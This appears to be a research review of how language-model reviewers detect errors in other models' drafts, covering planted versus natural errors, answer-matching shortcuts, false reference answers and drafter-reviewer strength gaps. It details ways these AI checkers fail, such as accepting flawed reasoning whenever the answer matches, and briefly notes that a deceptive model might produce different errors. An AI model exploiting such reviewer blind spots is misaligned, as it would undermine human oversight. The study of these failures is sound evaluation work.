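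Human checking can fix many of these problems, but it takes a lot of work. For one of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues started with 187 expert-written solutions to questions in mathematics, science and finance, and had GPT-4 plant an error in each. They kept only 95 questions after manual review. Some of the original solutions contained mistakes or were too brief to check, and in other cases GPT-4 hadn't introduced a reasonable error. Four of the 95 altered solutions still reached the right answer. In another dataset, experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 flawed solutions, often to make the errors subtler.

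Checking that each planted error is valid doesn't make the collection representative of the errors models make on their own. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that plant and check the errors may share biases with the models that review them. If so, the planted errors will tend to be ones that language models find noticeable, and the detection rate will overstate how well reviewing models catch errors that only a human expert would spot.

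### The case for planting errors anyway

Collecting natural errors, the main alternative, also has a selection problem, because the collection can only contain errors that somebody found. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and expert labelers find 70. If a reviewer catches 63 of those 70 and none of the rest, its measured detection rate is 90%, but its true rate is 63%.

McAleese and colleagues found evidence that people miss many problems in models' answers. They ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first person had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The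 two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem. But a natural-error test that relied on the first ratings would have labelled all these answers sound and counted the model's correct flags as false alarms.

Even errors that people find can be hard to label. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians evaluate GPT-4's answers to each of 319 difficult medical questions, and the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers left those out of their main results. In another part of the project, two medical reviewers read every sentence of 220 model-written arguments about surgery. In 20% of the sentences, only one reviewer found a problem. Experts also disagree about planted errors, as the audits show, but researchers at least know what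 they changed to plant them.

Knowing which error was planted makes reviews easier to judge. The people who compared critiques for McAleese and colleagues agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a planted bug. Planted bugs also seem to have helped with training, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests on both natural and planted bugs. So training on planted errors can help a reviewer catch natural ones, even if its results on planted errors are a poor measure of how many natural ones it will catch.

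Planting also lets researchers control the difficulty. They can put a subtle and a blatant version of an error in the same paper, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, or compare a document with and without the error. Natural errors on hard and easy problems differ in many ways at once, so it's harder to tell why a reviewer missed one. Researchers can also plant kinds of serious errors that occur too rarely on their own to collect.

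Planted errors are good for comparing reviewers and finding their weaknesses. A reviewer that misses half of the omissions planted in a set of proofs is bad at detecting omissions, provided the planted omissions are valid errors. But a reviewer that catches nearly all of them may still miss omissions in a model's own proofs, because those may occur where the argument looks complete. To estimate how many natural errors a reviewer will miss, researchers need to measure the detection rate on natural errors, ideally with the same reviewer and the same kind of task.

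### What tests with natural errors show

The best-known collections of natural errors are in mathematics. ProcessBench contains model-written solutions to problems ranging from primary school arithmetic to olympiads. One checking model scored more than twice as high on it as on Hard2Verify, the newer olympiad collection by Pandit and colleagues, although the errors in both are natural. A detection rate measured on one set of natural errors can therefore be badly wrong for another, especially if the second set has harder problems and solutions written by a stronger model.

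The result on natural errors also depends on how people use the reviewing model. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to find the first wrong step in existing model-written solutions. The solutions had no planted errors and no labels showing which steps were right. Instead, the model learned from its own estimates of where each solution went wrong, made for several solutions together. On ProcessBench, the trained version was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the original model judging each solution separately, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The original model's score therefore understated what it could learn to detect without new information from people.

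FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, covers more subjects but mixes natural and planted errors. Only one of its five datasets, Adversarial MedQA, consists of errors a model made while trying to answer correctly. The table shows how often the best model named the same error as an expert, according to another model that compared the two descriptions.

| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Errors correctly named by the best model |
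|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural: GPT-4's own mistakes on medical questions | 80% |
| CELS | Unplanted, but in arguments for an assigned answer | 82% for surgery, 82% for law, 87% for Lojban |
| Modified TheoremQA | Planted by GPT-4 and checked by people | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Planted by GPT-4, with most revised by experts | 69% |
| Python650 | Bugs planted in correct programs by GPT-4 | Not measured |

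CELS falls between planted errors and errors models make on their own. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to argue for both possible answers to each question, including questions about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their instructions didn't specify which mistakes to make, but half of the arguments had to defend a wrong answer. A model defending a wrong answer has to produce a flawed argument that sounds convincing, so its errors may differ from the ones it makes when asked for the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues also warn that a deceptive model might produce a different mix of errors from the one in their collection.

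The scores don't show a consistent gap between natural and planted errors. Adversarial MedQA's result falls between those for the two planted datasets with comparable scores, and the errors that experts had revised were the hardest to name. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects differ and the researchers deliberately chose medical questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, but it adds to the evidence that the care taken in planting errors matters a great deal.

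Adversarial MedQA also comes closest to having a stronger model review mistakes a weaker one made on its own. The best reviewer was OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model much more capable than the GPT-4 version that wrote the answers. It named the error the expert had found in 80% of the flawed answers, while a single clinician given the same task did so in 34%. But each question had five possible answers, so o3 could often have worked out the right one and then looked for where GPT-4's argument departed from it.

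## Does the reviewer check the reasoning or only the answer?

A capable reviewer can judge a draft by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without following the draft's reasoning. A reviewer that does this will reject the draft that wrongly answers 45 km/h, but it will accept the one that cancels the 6s in 16/64, because the result, 1/4, is correct.

When a reviewer judges drafts only by their answers, the shortcut is hard to notice because it usually gives the right verdict. Most drafts with right answers are sound, and nearly all drafts with wrong answers are flawed. If most flawed drafts in a test have wrong answers, a reviewer can get a high detection rate without checking any steps. Researchers can expose the shortcut by testing the reviewer on flawed drafts that have right answers, or by changing the answer it believes is correct while keeping the draft the same.

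### Physics solutions with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues checked both the reasoning and the answers in 237 physics solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and the researchers planted no errors. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but flawed reasoning.

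Eight reviewers, ranging from the open model Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, looked for the first false step in each solution. The researchers varied what they told the reviewers about the answer. When an answer was "certified", they told the reviewers it was known to be correct and warned them that a solution can reach the correct answer despite an earlier false step.

| What the reviewer saw besides the problem and the draft | Average balanced accuracy | First false step correctly named |
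|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| A reference answer that might be wrong | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| A certified reference answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Its own earlier verdict, then a certified answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The models seem to review much better when they have the certified answer, but on average they still score lower than a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags any draft whose answer differs from the certified one. That rule would catch 83 of the 107 flawed drafts and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

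The improvement came from the drafts with wrong answers, where the certified answer raised the average detection rate by 29.9 points, from about 65% to 95%. With the answer, weak reviewers did nearly as well as strong ones. Qwen3-32B, which had been close to guessing without it, caught 96.2% of these drafts, and Fable 5 caught 98.8%.

On the 24 drafts that had flawed reasoning but the right answer, the average detection rate fell by 8.3 points with the certified answer, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the certified answer may have made no difference, but there is no evidence that it helped.

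Reviewers that saw the answer after giving a verdict showed the same pattern. They reversed their verdicts on 93.8% of the wrong-answer drafts they had passed, but on only 18.0% of the flawed drafts with right answers. They also withdrew some correct flags when they saw that a flawed draft had the right answer, beyond those they withdrew when simply asked to reconsider.

A reference answer helped reviewers name the first false step, but it also increased the share of flawed drafts in which they named a step that was too late, from 20.9% to 34.7%. Reviewers that start from a wrong answer and work backwards would tend to make this mistake, though the experiment doesn't prove that they worked this way. *C2-Faith* (2026) also found that reviewers detect that a draft contains a bad step more reliably than they identify which step it is.

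The result for flawed drafts with right answers is imprecise because there were only 24 of them. A reviewer that catches 12 of the 24 has a Wilson interval from 31% to 69%. Most of the errors in these drafts also did not affect the conclusion. The lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the drafts, and the labelling process used the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook when the answer was right.

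The scores for naming the first false step are uncertain too. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and a separate process using two AI models labelled all of them. When the physicists and the AI process both named a false step in a solution, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

### Swapping the certified answer

The second experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares verdicts on the same draft. For example, a reviewer might be given the 45 km/h draft and told that 45 is known to be correct. The flaw is still there, so a reviewer that checks the argument should still object.

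Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the reviewers 82 drafts with wrong answers. When they told the reviewers that a draft's wrong answer was correct, the share of drafts flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer. Even Fable 5, a strong reviewer, flagged only 19% of the drafts when given the false answer, compared with 83% when given no reference answer.

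Reviewers shown a false reference answer often passed drafts whose errors they could find without one. In 177 cases, a reviewer with no reference answer had identified the exact step that contained the error. The same reviewer passed the draft in 98 of those cases when it saw the false answer, but in only two when it saw the true one.

The researchers also tried the reverse. They gave reviewers 50 sound drafts and, for each one, told them that a wrong answer was correct. The flag rate rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the new flags, the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the draft instead of its final answer. For example, a reviewer told that the average speed was 45 km/h might find a "mistake" in a correct division. A specific criticism can therefore look like evidence of careful checking when the reviewer has only noticed that two answers differ.

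A reviewer can reasonably give weight to an answer that is supposedly known to be correct. The swap shows how heavily the verdicts depend on that answer, but not how often reviewers fail when the answer is true. Reference answers are also sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely had incorrect or physically defective reference answers. They corrected these answers before testing the reviewers, but a test that kept the errors could reward a draft for repeating them.

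False reference solutions can also distort marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. A correct solution reduced the average error of their combined marks from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%, while a deliberately false one raised it to 31.6%. The models were instructed to mark strictly against the solution, so they were partly following instructions.

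Models don't always defer to a reference, though. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked models to grade by the new references. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it relied on what it already knew. GPT-5 mostly followed the wrong references, so its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The test scored this as correct, but the same behaviour in a review of reasoning would let errors through.

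### Broken arguments with valid answers

Sun and colleagues had far more flawed drafts with right answers because they planted the flaws. Their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset contains 1,001 solutions, ranging from primary school to competition level. The table shows how often two open models rejected solutions with each of the dataset's four kinds of flaw. The prompt told both models to reject any solution with a logical gap, an invalid step or an invented premise, even if the answer was right.

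| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 100% |
| Premise missing from the question | 68% | 73% |
| Missing step | 41% | 38% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% | 50% |

The main experiment used nine reasoning models and three comparison tasks: solving the original problems, grading sound solutions, and grading solutions whose reasoning and answers were both wrong. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and caught at least 97.4% of the wrong-answer solutions.

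The models did much worse on solutions with a valid answer but invalid reasoning. Newer models generally caught more of these. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Fable 5 did best at 83.4%, though it still gave full marks to about one in six.

Some of the gap may come from the kind of flaw rather than from whether the answer was right. The wrong-answer solutions contained mistakes such as bad arithmetic or a misread question, while the valid-answer ones had missing or shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues ruled out writing style as the main explanation. When they had a model write wrong-answer solutions in the style of the originals, five of the reviewers still caught 89% to nearly 100% of them.

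People seemed less affected by valid answers. In a study of 195 adults, participants solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with valid answers, a gap of only about six points. But they also wrongly marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any of the models. Their balanced accuracy was about 79%, against 71% to 74% for GPT-5 and at least 87% for Fable 5. The participants also saw only primary-school problems, so the evidence that people have a smaller gap between solving and grading is stronger than the evidence that they are better reviewers.

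### Why a valid answer changes the verdict

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify how each reviewer worked and how it dealt with the flaw. Reviewers often solved the problem first and then checked whether the answers matched. Some missed the flaw, and others noticed something odd but invented a justification for it. People who classified 100 of the same cases agreed with Haiku only about three-quarters of the time, so exactly how common each behavior was is uncertain.

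In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The flawed solution justifies its answer of 20 with a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the claim that only 20 fits. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with working equivalent to t + 2t = 60, although the solution contains no such calculation.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its verdict, so the researchers also examined the internal activity of four open models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on this activity to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on cases that the model had judged correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

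Sun and colleagues conclude that a valid answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict instead of detecting valid reasoning, since the verdict was correct in all the training cases. The probe would then fail whenever the model was wrong.

Probes trained on all the cases, including the model's mistakes, gave mixed results. One did little better than chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted. But in a breakdown by kind of flaw, a probe classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the model itself rejected only 23%. The model's internal activity may therefore contain signs of the shuffling that don't affect its verdict.

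The strongest evidence comes from patching, which changes a model's internal activity during a review. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with the answer changed by one, such as 21 instead of 20. They recorded the model's activity at the changed answer and inserted it while the model reviewed the original solution. This switched the verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

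Patching shows that the answer influences the verdict, but not that the model would have noticed the flawed reasoning if the answer had been wrong. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted an algebra solution made up of empty jargon. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient in the answer was wrong, but still didn't object to the jargon.

### Is a skipped step a flaw?

A critic could say that some of these models were right to give full marks. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so he travels 25 miles between stops, but it doesn't show the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the omission as minor and gave full marks, and many teachers would do the same.

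The critic has a good case about missing steps. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule for labelling errors, Henry's solution would count as sound because it contains no false statements. Human graders were also close to chance on missing steps. The models' grading instructions mentioned "logical leaps" but gave no example of a missing step.

Failing to penalize shuffled steps is harder to excuse, since the instructions included an example marked one out of three. But a reader can often put the steps back in order, and a model may reasonably give more weight to whether the calculation works. Missing and shuffled steps make up 487 of the 1,001 flawed solutions, so the overall scores partly measure how strictly a model grades.

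The objection doesn't apply to the other failures. If a question no longer includes the number of vehicles Jeff has, a solution that uses 60 relies on an invented fact. GPT-oss-20B accepted 32% of the solutions with a missing premise, and Qwen3-235B accepted 27%. So the weakness is real, but a score such as GPT-5's 51.6% probably overstates how often a model accepts reasoning that most people would call invalid.

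Skipped steps can matter more outside mathematics homework. A reader can fill in Henry's subtraction, but can't assume that a clinician carried out a check the record doesn't mention. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), reviewers had more trouble with missing steps and misused clinical evidence than with wrong doses or patient identifiers.

A draft can also avoid the work the task was meant to test, even if no step is false or missing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a solution that finds a number by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval, when the question was designed to test analysis. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the task, so checking each step won't settle it. The method matters in an exam, but an engineer who only needs the number may be happy with the solution.

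### A measure that was supposed to check reasoning

Checking only the answer also affects how researchers compare drafters. Pass@k, a common measure, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer, so it counts lucky guesses. A newer version, chain-of-thought Pass@k (CoT-Pass@k), counts an attempt only if the answer is right and an AI judge approves the reasoning.

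In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether three judge models checked the reasoning or only the answer. The test started with 720 solutions that had correct answers, written by two small Qwen models for competition and school problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four altered copies of each solution. One of the judges, R1-distill, is the small model that the designers of CoT-Pass@k had used.

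| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | About 85% | About 92% | About 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

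Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. When only the final answer was changed, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most of the solutions. They rejected fewer when the same wrong answer appeared throughout, even though the reasoning then contained more errors. Both judges seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

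Some of the edits may have been harmless. The researchers didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, and a judge could reasonably treat an isolated wrong number as a slip. Harmless edits can't explain why two judges preferred the solutions with the wrong answer throughout. But none of the three judges is among the strongest current models, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of how those models would do.

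The audit changes how to read the measure's results. With up to 64 attempts per problem, requiring a judge's approval lowered older drafters' scores by an average of 19.7 points, but newer drafters' scores by only 4.1. The newer models may reason better, but the drop could also be small because the judge approves almost any reasoning with a matching answer, and the measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

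### Students who get the right answer by a wrong method

Teachers saw students reach correct answers through flawed reasoning long before language models existed. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examines 20,964 students' answers, each with a short explanation, to 15 mathematics questions. One question was (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8 and make the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives −3, which is correct, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

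Only 343 of the responses combined a right answer with a misconception, and 71% of those came from two questions. In both, a common wrong method happened to work for the numbers given. Changing the numbers would turn many of these responses into ordinary wrong answers, just as cancelling the 6s fails for 16/62. A reviewer could test a draft the same way if its method is clear enough to repeat with other numbers.

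On 61 right answers with misconceptions behind them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6% of the misconceptions, compared with 57% for a small model trained specifically for the task. The small model was nearly perfect at recognising misconceptions behind wrong answers, so it had probably learned to rely on the answer. Right answers with misconceptions are so rare that Gemini would still raise about four false alarms for each one it caught.

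Students' explanations averaged only 16 words, so they may be a poor guide to long drafts written by models. Imran and Bulathwela therefore also tested Gemini on competition mathematics solutions that a model had written, with errors labelled by people. Gemini caught 93.5% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers. The model had made these errors itself, and the 10.5-point gap is much smaller than most of the gaps in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Tests that use deliberately damaged solutions may therefore exaggerate how much harder errors are to catch when the answer is right.

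*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested an open model, Gemma 4, with and without a mark scheme describing the expected method. Here, too, the reference material didn't help the reviewer catch more flawed reasoning behind right answers, as Gemma caught 84% of the misconceptions either way. But the mark scheme did lower its false alarm rate on sound answers, from 25.4% to 18.0%.

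### Two kinds of flawed draft, two detection rates

A test of reasoning review should report separate detection rates for flawed drafts with wrong answers and flawed drafts with right ones, because a combined rate depends on how many of each the test contains. When given the certified answer, Yeadon and colleagues' reviewers caught an average of 83.6% of the flawed physics drafts, 83 of which had wrong answers and 24 right ones. If 24 had had wrong answers and 83 right ones, the same reviewers would have caught only about 55%.

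The report should also include whether the reviewer had a reference answer. In the physics study, supplying one raised the overall detection rate by about 22 points, but there was no sign that reviewers got better at catching bad reasoning behind right answers. Unsolved research problems have no reference answer, so the rate without one is the relevant figure for them. Yeadon and colleagues recommend always testing reviewers without a reference answer, and repeating some reviews with a false one to see how many verdicts change.

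## How much does it help that the reviewer is stronger?

Without a reference answer, a reviewer must rely on its own ability, so a stronger one should catch more flaws. But "stronger" can mean better at solving the task, better at judging an argument, or harder to mislead. These abilities don't always go together. For example, a good mathematician can referee papers carelessly, and even a careful referee can give way to a confident author.

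Studies usually rank reviewers by how many problems they solve, which is easy to score, and then check whether the better solvers also give better verdicts. This doesn't measure resistance to being misled, which needs its own test. Fable 5 is a strong solver, but in the physics experiment it passed most wrong drafts once someone told it that their answers were correct.

### Good solvers and good judges

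*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested the assumption that checking is easier than solving. It found that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right. Explicit criteria for judging improved their accuracy.

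This seems to contradict the finding by Pandit and colleagues that models judged the steps of their own olympiad solutions more accurately than they wrote them. But that comparison shows only that the models judged better than a reviewer that approves every step. If 70% of a model's steps are right, such a reviewer will also be right 70% of the time.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* gives better evidence that the two skills differ. Six models judged olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the gap came from flawed proofs, where the small models' miss rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the large models'. False alarm rates differed by about one point.

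The small models could find most of these errors with the right prompts. The researchers had a coding agent search for better prompts, and it produced 12. GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified all but a handful of 140 errors with at least one of them. Reviewers tended to fill gaps in a proof silently and then approve it, so one prompt told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

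Prompts designed to find errors also made reviewers wrongly flag more sound proofs, up to 37% of them. The researchers therefore built a second set of 12 reviews and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the large models. The model was no better at solving olympiad problems than before, so the gain must have come from the way the reviews were set up.

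A reviewer can also notice an error and still judge the work badly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases where a model marking students' mathematics pointed out the key error but still gave too many marks.

### The drafter's strength matters too

*Variation in Verification* is the broadest study of how a model's skill at solving problems relates to its skill at judging drafts. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote and reviewed drafts on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers counted a draft as correct if its final answer was correct, even if its reasoning was flawed.

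Better solvers were generally better reviewers, but detection also depended heavily on which model wrote the draft. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics drafts from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every drafter had got wrong at least once, so the stronger drafter wasn't simply failing on harder problems. Nearly every reviewer showed the same pattern.

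The study's examples suggest a reason for the drop. Weak drafters often contradict themselves, which gives the reviewer something to notice. A strong drafter that overlooks a case early tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks orderly. Faulty reference answers could also explain some of the drop, because they make some of a strong drafter's correct answers count as errors.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found a similar effect with reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed a fixed cut-off more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version.

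A detection rate therefore depends on both the drafter and the reviewer. If a team measures its reviewer on drafts from a small model and then upgrades the drafter, fewer drafts will probably be wrong, but the reviewer will probably miss a larger share of those that are. Suppose the old drafter is wrong 40% of the time and the reviewer catches 68% of its wrong answers. About 13 wrong answers per 100 drafts get through. If the new drafter is wrong 15% of the time and the reviewer catches 17% of its wrong answers, about 12 get through, almost as many as before, even though the new drafter is wrong less than half as often.

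### Where extra strength stops paying

How much solving skill helps a reviewer depends on the problem's difficulty. *Variation in Verification* defined difficulty by how often its models solved a problem.

On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the reviewer's solving skill. On hard mathematics problems, it rose a little and then levelled off at about 65%. On easy problems, skill helped throughout, but among the strongest reviewers, those with nearly the same solving skill differed widely in how well they judged.

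The study also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller reviewer, by how much each improved the accuracy of the drafts that remained after review. GPT-4o had the clearest advantage on problems of medium difficulty with weak or middling drafters. With a strong drafter, or on very easy or very hard problems, the two reviewers gave similar results, and neither improved accuracy much.

GPT-4o is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Problems that were hard for these 15 models may now be easy, so the level at which accuracy stops rising has probably moved. Two newer reviewers in the study, which reasoned at length before giving a verdict, still caught fewer errors from strong drafters than from weak ones. So the gap in strength between drafter and reviewer probably matters more than the reviewer's strength alone.

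### Reviewing the draft or solving the problem again

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares different reviewers while keeping almost everything else the same. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each mathematics problem. When the answers differed, a reviewer judged one solution per distinct answer, and a fixed rule used the verdicts to choose an answer. The alternative was to take the most common answer.

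With GPT-OSS-120B as reviewer, this method beat the majority vote by 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. When the small models reviewed their own solutions with the same prompt and rule, they did 2.2 to 3.3 points worse than the vote, although the smallest of these losses could be due to chance.

The strength of the evidence in each verdict explains the difference. In the development data, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. To justify choosing the lone answer, the reviewer's approval has to be at least

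(0.778 / 0.222) / (0.097 / 0.903) ≈ 32

times as likely for a correct solution as for a wrong one. On the primary school problems, GPT-OSS-120B's approval was 47.5 times as likely for a correct solution. For the small models reviewing themselves, the figure was 1.6, so their approval said almost nothing about whether a solution was right.

The small models often looked at the right part of the problem but misread it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The reviewer quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing.

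Agrawal and colleagues point out two gaps in their evidence. GPT-OSS-120B was larger than the drafters, came from a different family and had training in reasoning, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. They also didn't have it answer the original problems on its own, so it may have chosen well because it could already solve them.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026) ran that missing comparison in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, in a related setting where the reviewer improves a draft instead of judging it. In one test, GPT-4o-mini drafted answers to 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, and the stronger Gemini Flash reviewed the drafts. The researchers measured accuracy under four conditions.

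| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini answers alone | 33.3% |
| Gemini Flash reviews and improves GPT-4o-mini's draft | 87.4% |
| Gemini Flash answers with no draft | 89.9% |
| Gemini Flash reviews an empty draft | 90.4% |

The empty draft was structured like an answer, with two generic reasons and an arbitrary letter, but contained nothing about the question. It used the same prompt as the real draft.

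Review appears to have raised accuracy by 54.0 points. The other two conditions split this gain into three steps:

- **Re-solving:** replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini Flash, with no draft, added 56.6 points.
- **Format:** adding the review prompt and an empty draft added 0.5 points.
- **Content:** replacing the empty draft with the real one took away 3.0 points.

The steps add up to 54.1 because of rounding. The content effect was not statistically significant. Gemini got four questions right only with the real draft and ten right only with the empty draft. So almost all of the improvement came from Gemini's own ability to answer the questions, and there was no sign that the draft helped. A second pair of models showed a smaller gain, again mostly from re-solving the questions.

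### When a bad draft gets in the way

The results were different on 1,054 competition programming problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 28.5% alone. Gemini Flash solved 43.1% with no draft, 78.1% when it revised GPT-4o-mini's program, and 86.0% when it revised a program that contained only a few lines of structure.

Compared with the empty program, the content of the weak draft lowered Gemini's score by 7.9 points. Without that comparison, the draft would look very useful, since Gemini scored 35 points higher with it than without it. In the other pair of models, the draft's content lowered the score by 3.1 points, and both losses were statistically significant. The loss in that pair grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones.

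Ning and colleagues attribute the loss to anchoring, meaning that the reviewer stays too close to the draft. In one example, the reviewer kept the draft's fragile way of reading the input instead of writing a better one. A multiple-choice draft is easier to ignore because the reviewer can pick another letter.

The large gain from an empty program is harder to interpret. The prompt for the no-draft condition asked only for a program, while the review prompt also told the model to look carefully for errors. No condition used the review wording without a program, so the instruction to be careful may account for some of the gain.

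When the researchers swapped the roles, stronger models' drafts helped weaker reviewers. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 26.8 points higher with Gemini's real draft than with an empty one. But GPT-4o-mini's revisions lowered the accuracy of Gemini's answers from 89.9% to 57.6%.

These experiments measure the reviewer's final answers. They don't measure detection, because nobody asked the reviewer whether the draft was flawed or where it went wrong. A reviewer might replace a wrong answer without finding the error, or notice the error and then make a different one. Anchoring might also make reviewers miss flaws, but the results don't show whether it does.

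Studies of detection could include a control in which the reviewer sees only each draft's final answer. An empty draft wouldn't work because it has no flaw to catch. If a reviewer flags 85% of flawed drafts when it sees the full reasoning and 80% when it sees only the answers, it probably catches most of them by solving the problems itself. Researchers should run the same comparison on sound drafts, because seeing the reasoning may help the reviewer avoid false alarms even if it doesn't help it catch errors. They should also have the reviewer solve each problem alone, and report its detection rate separately for the problems it can and can't solve.

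### Shared blind spots

A reviewer that checks a solution by solving the problem again tends to miss errors it would make itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The models reviewed their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

The main measure, called verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the drafter's accuracy. Suppose a drafter gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong solutions, so 82% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 22 points. If the reviewer instead accepts 60% of the wrong solutions, the gain falls to 9 points.

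Gains were largest when models reviewed solutions from other model families and smallest when they reviewed their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the drafter's, even when the two models came from different families.

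One explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are the ones it has trouble detecting. Lu and colleagues suggest another, that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate review by the same model has less left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

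Gains were also larger for mathematics, logic and sudoku than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

A reviewer from another company can still make some of the same mistakes as the drafter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed more often if they shared a developer or architecture, but also if they were individually more accurate. As drafters and reviewers both improve, they may therefore share more of their mistakes.

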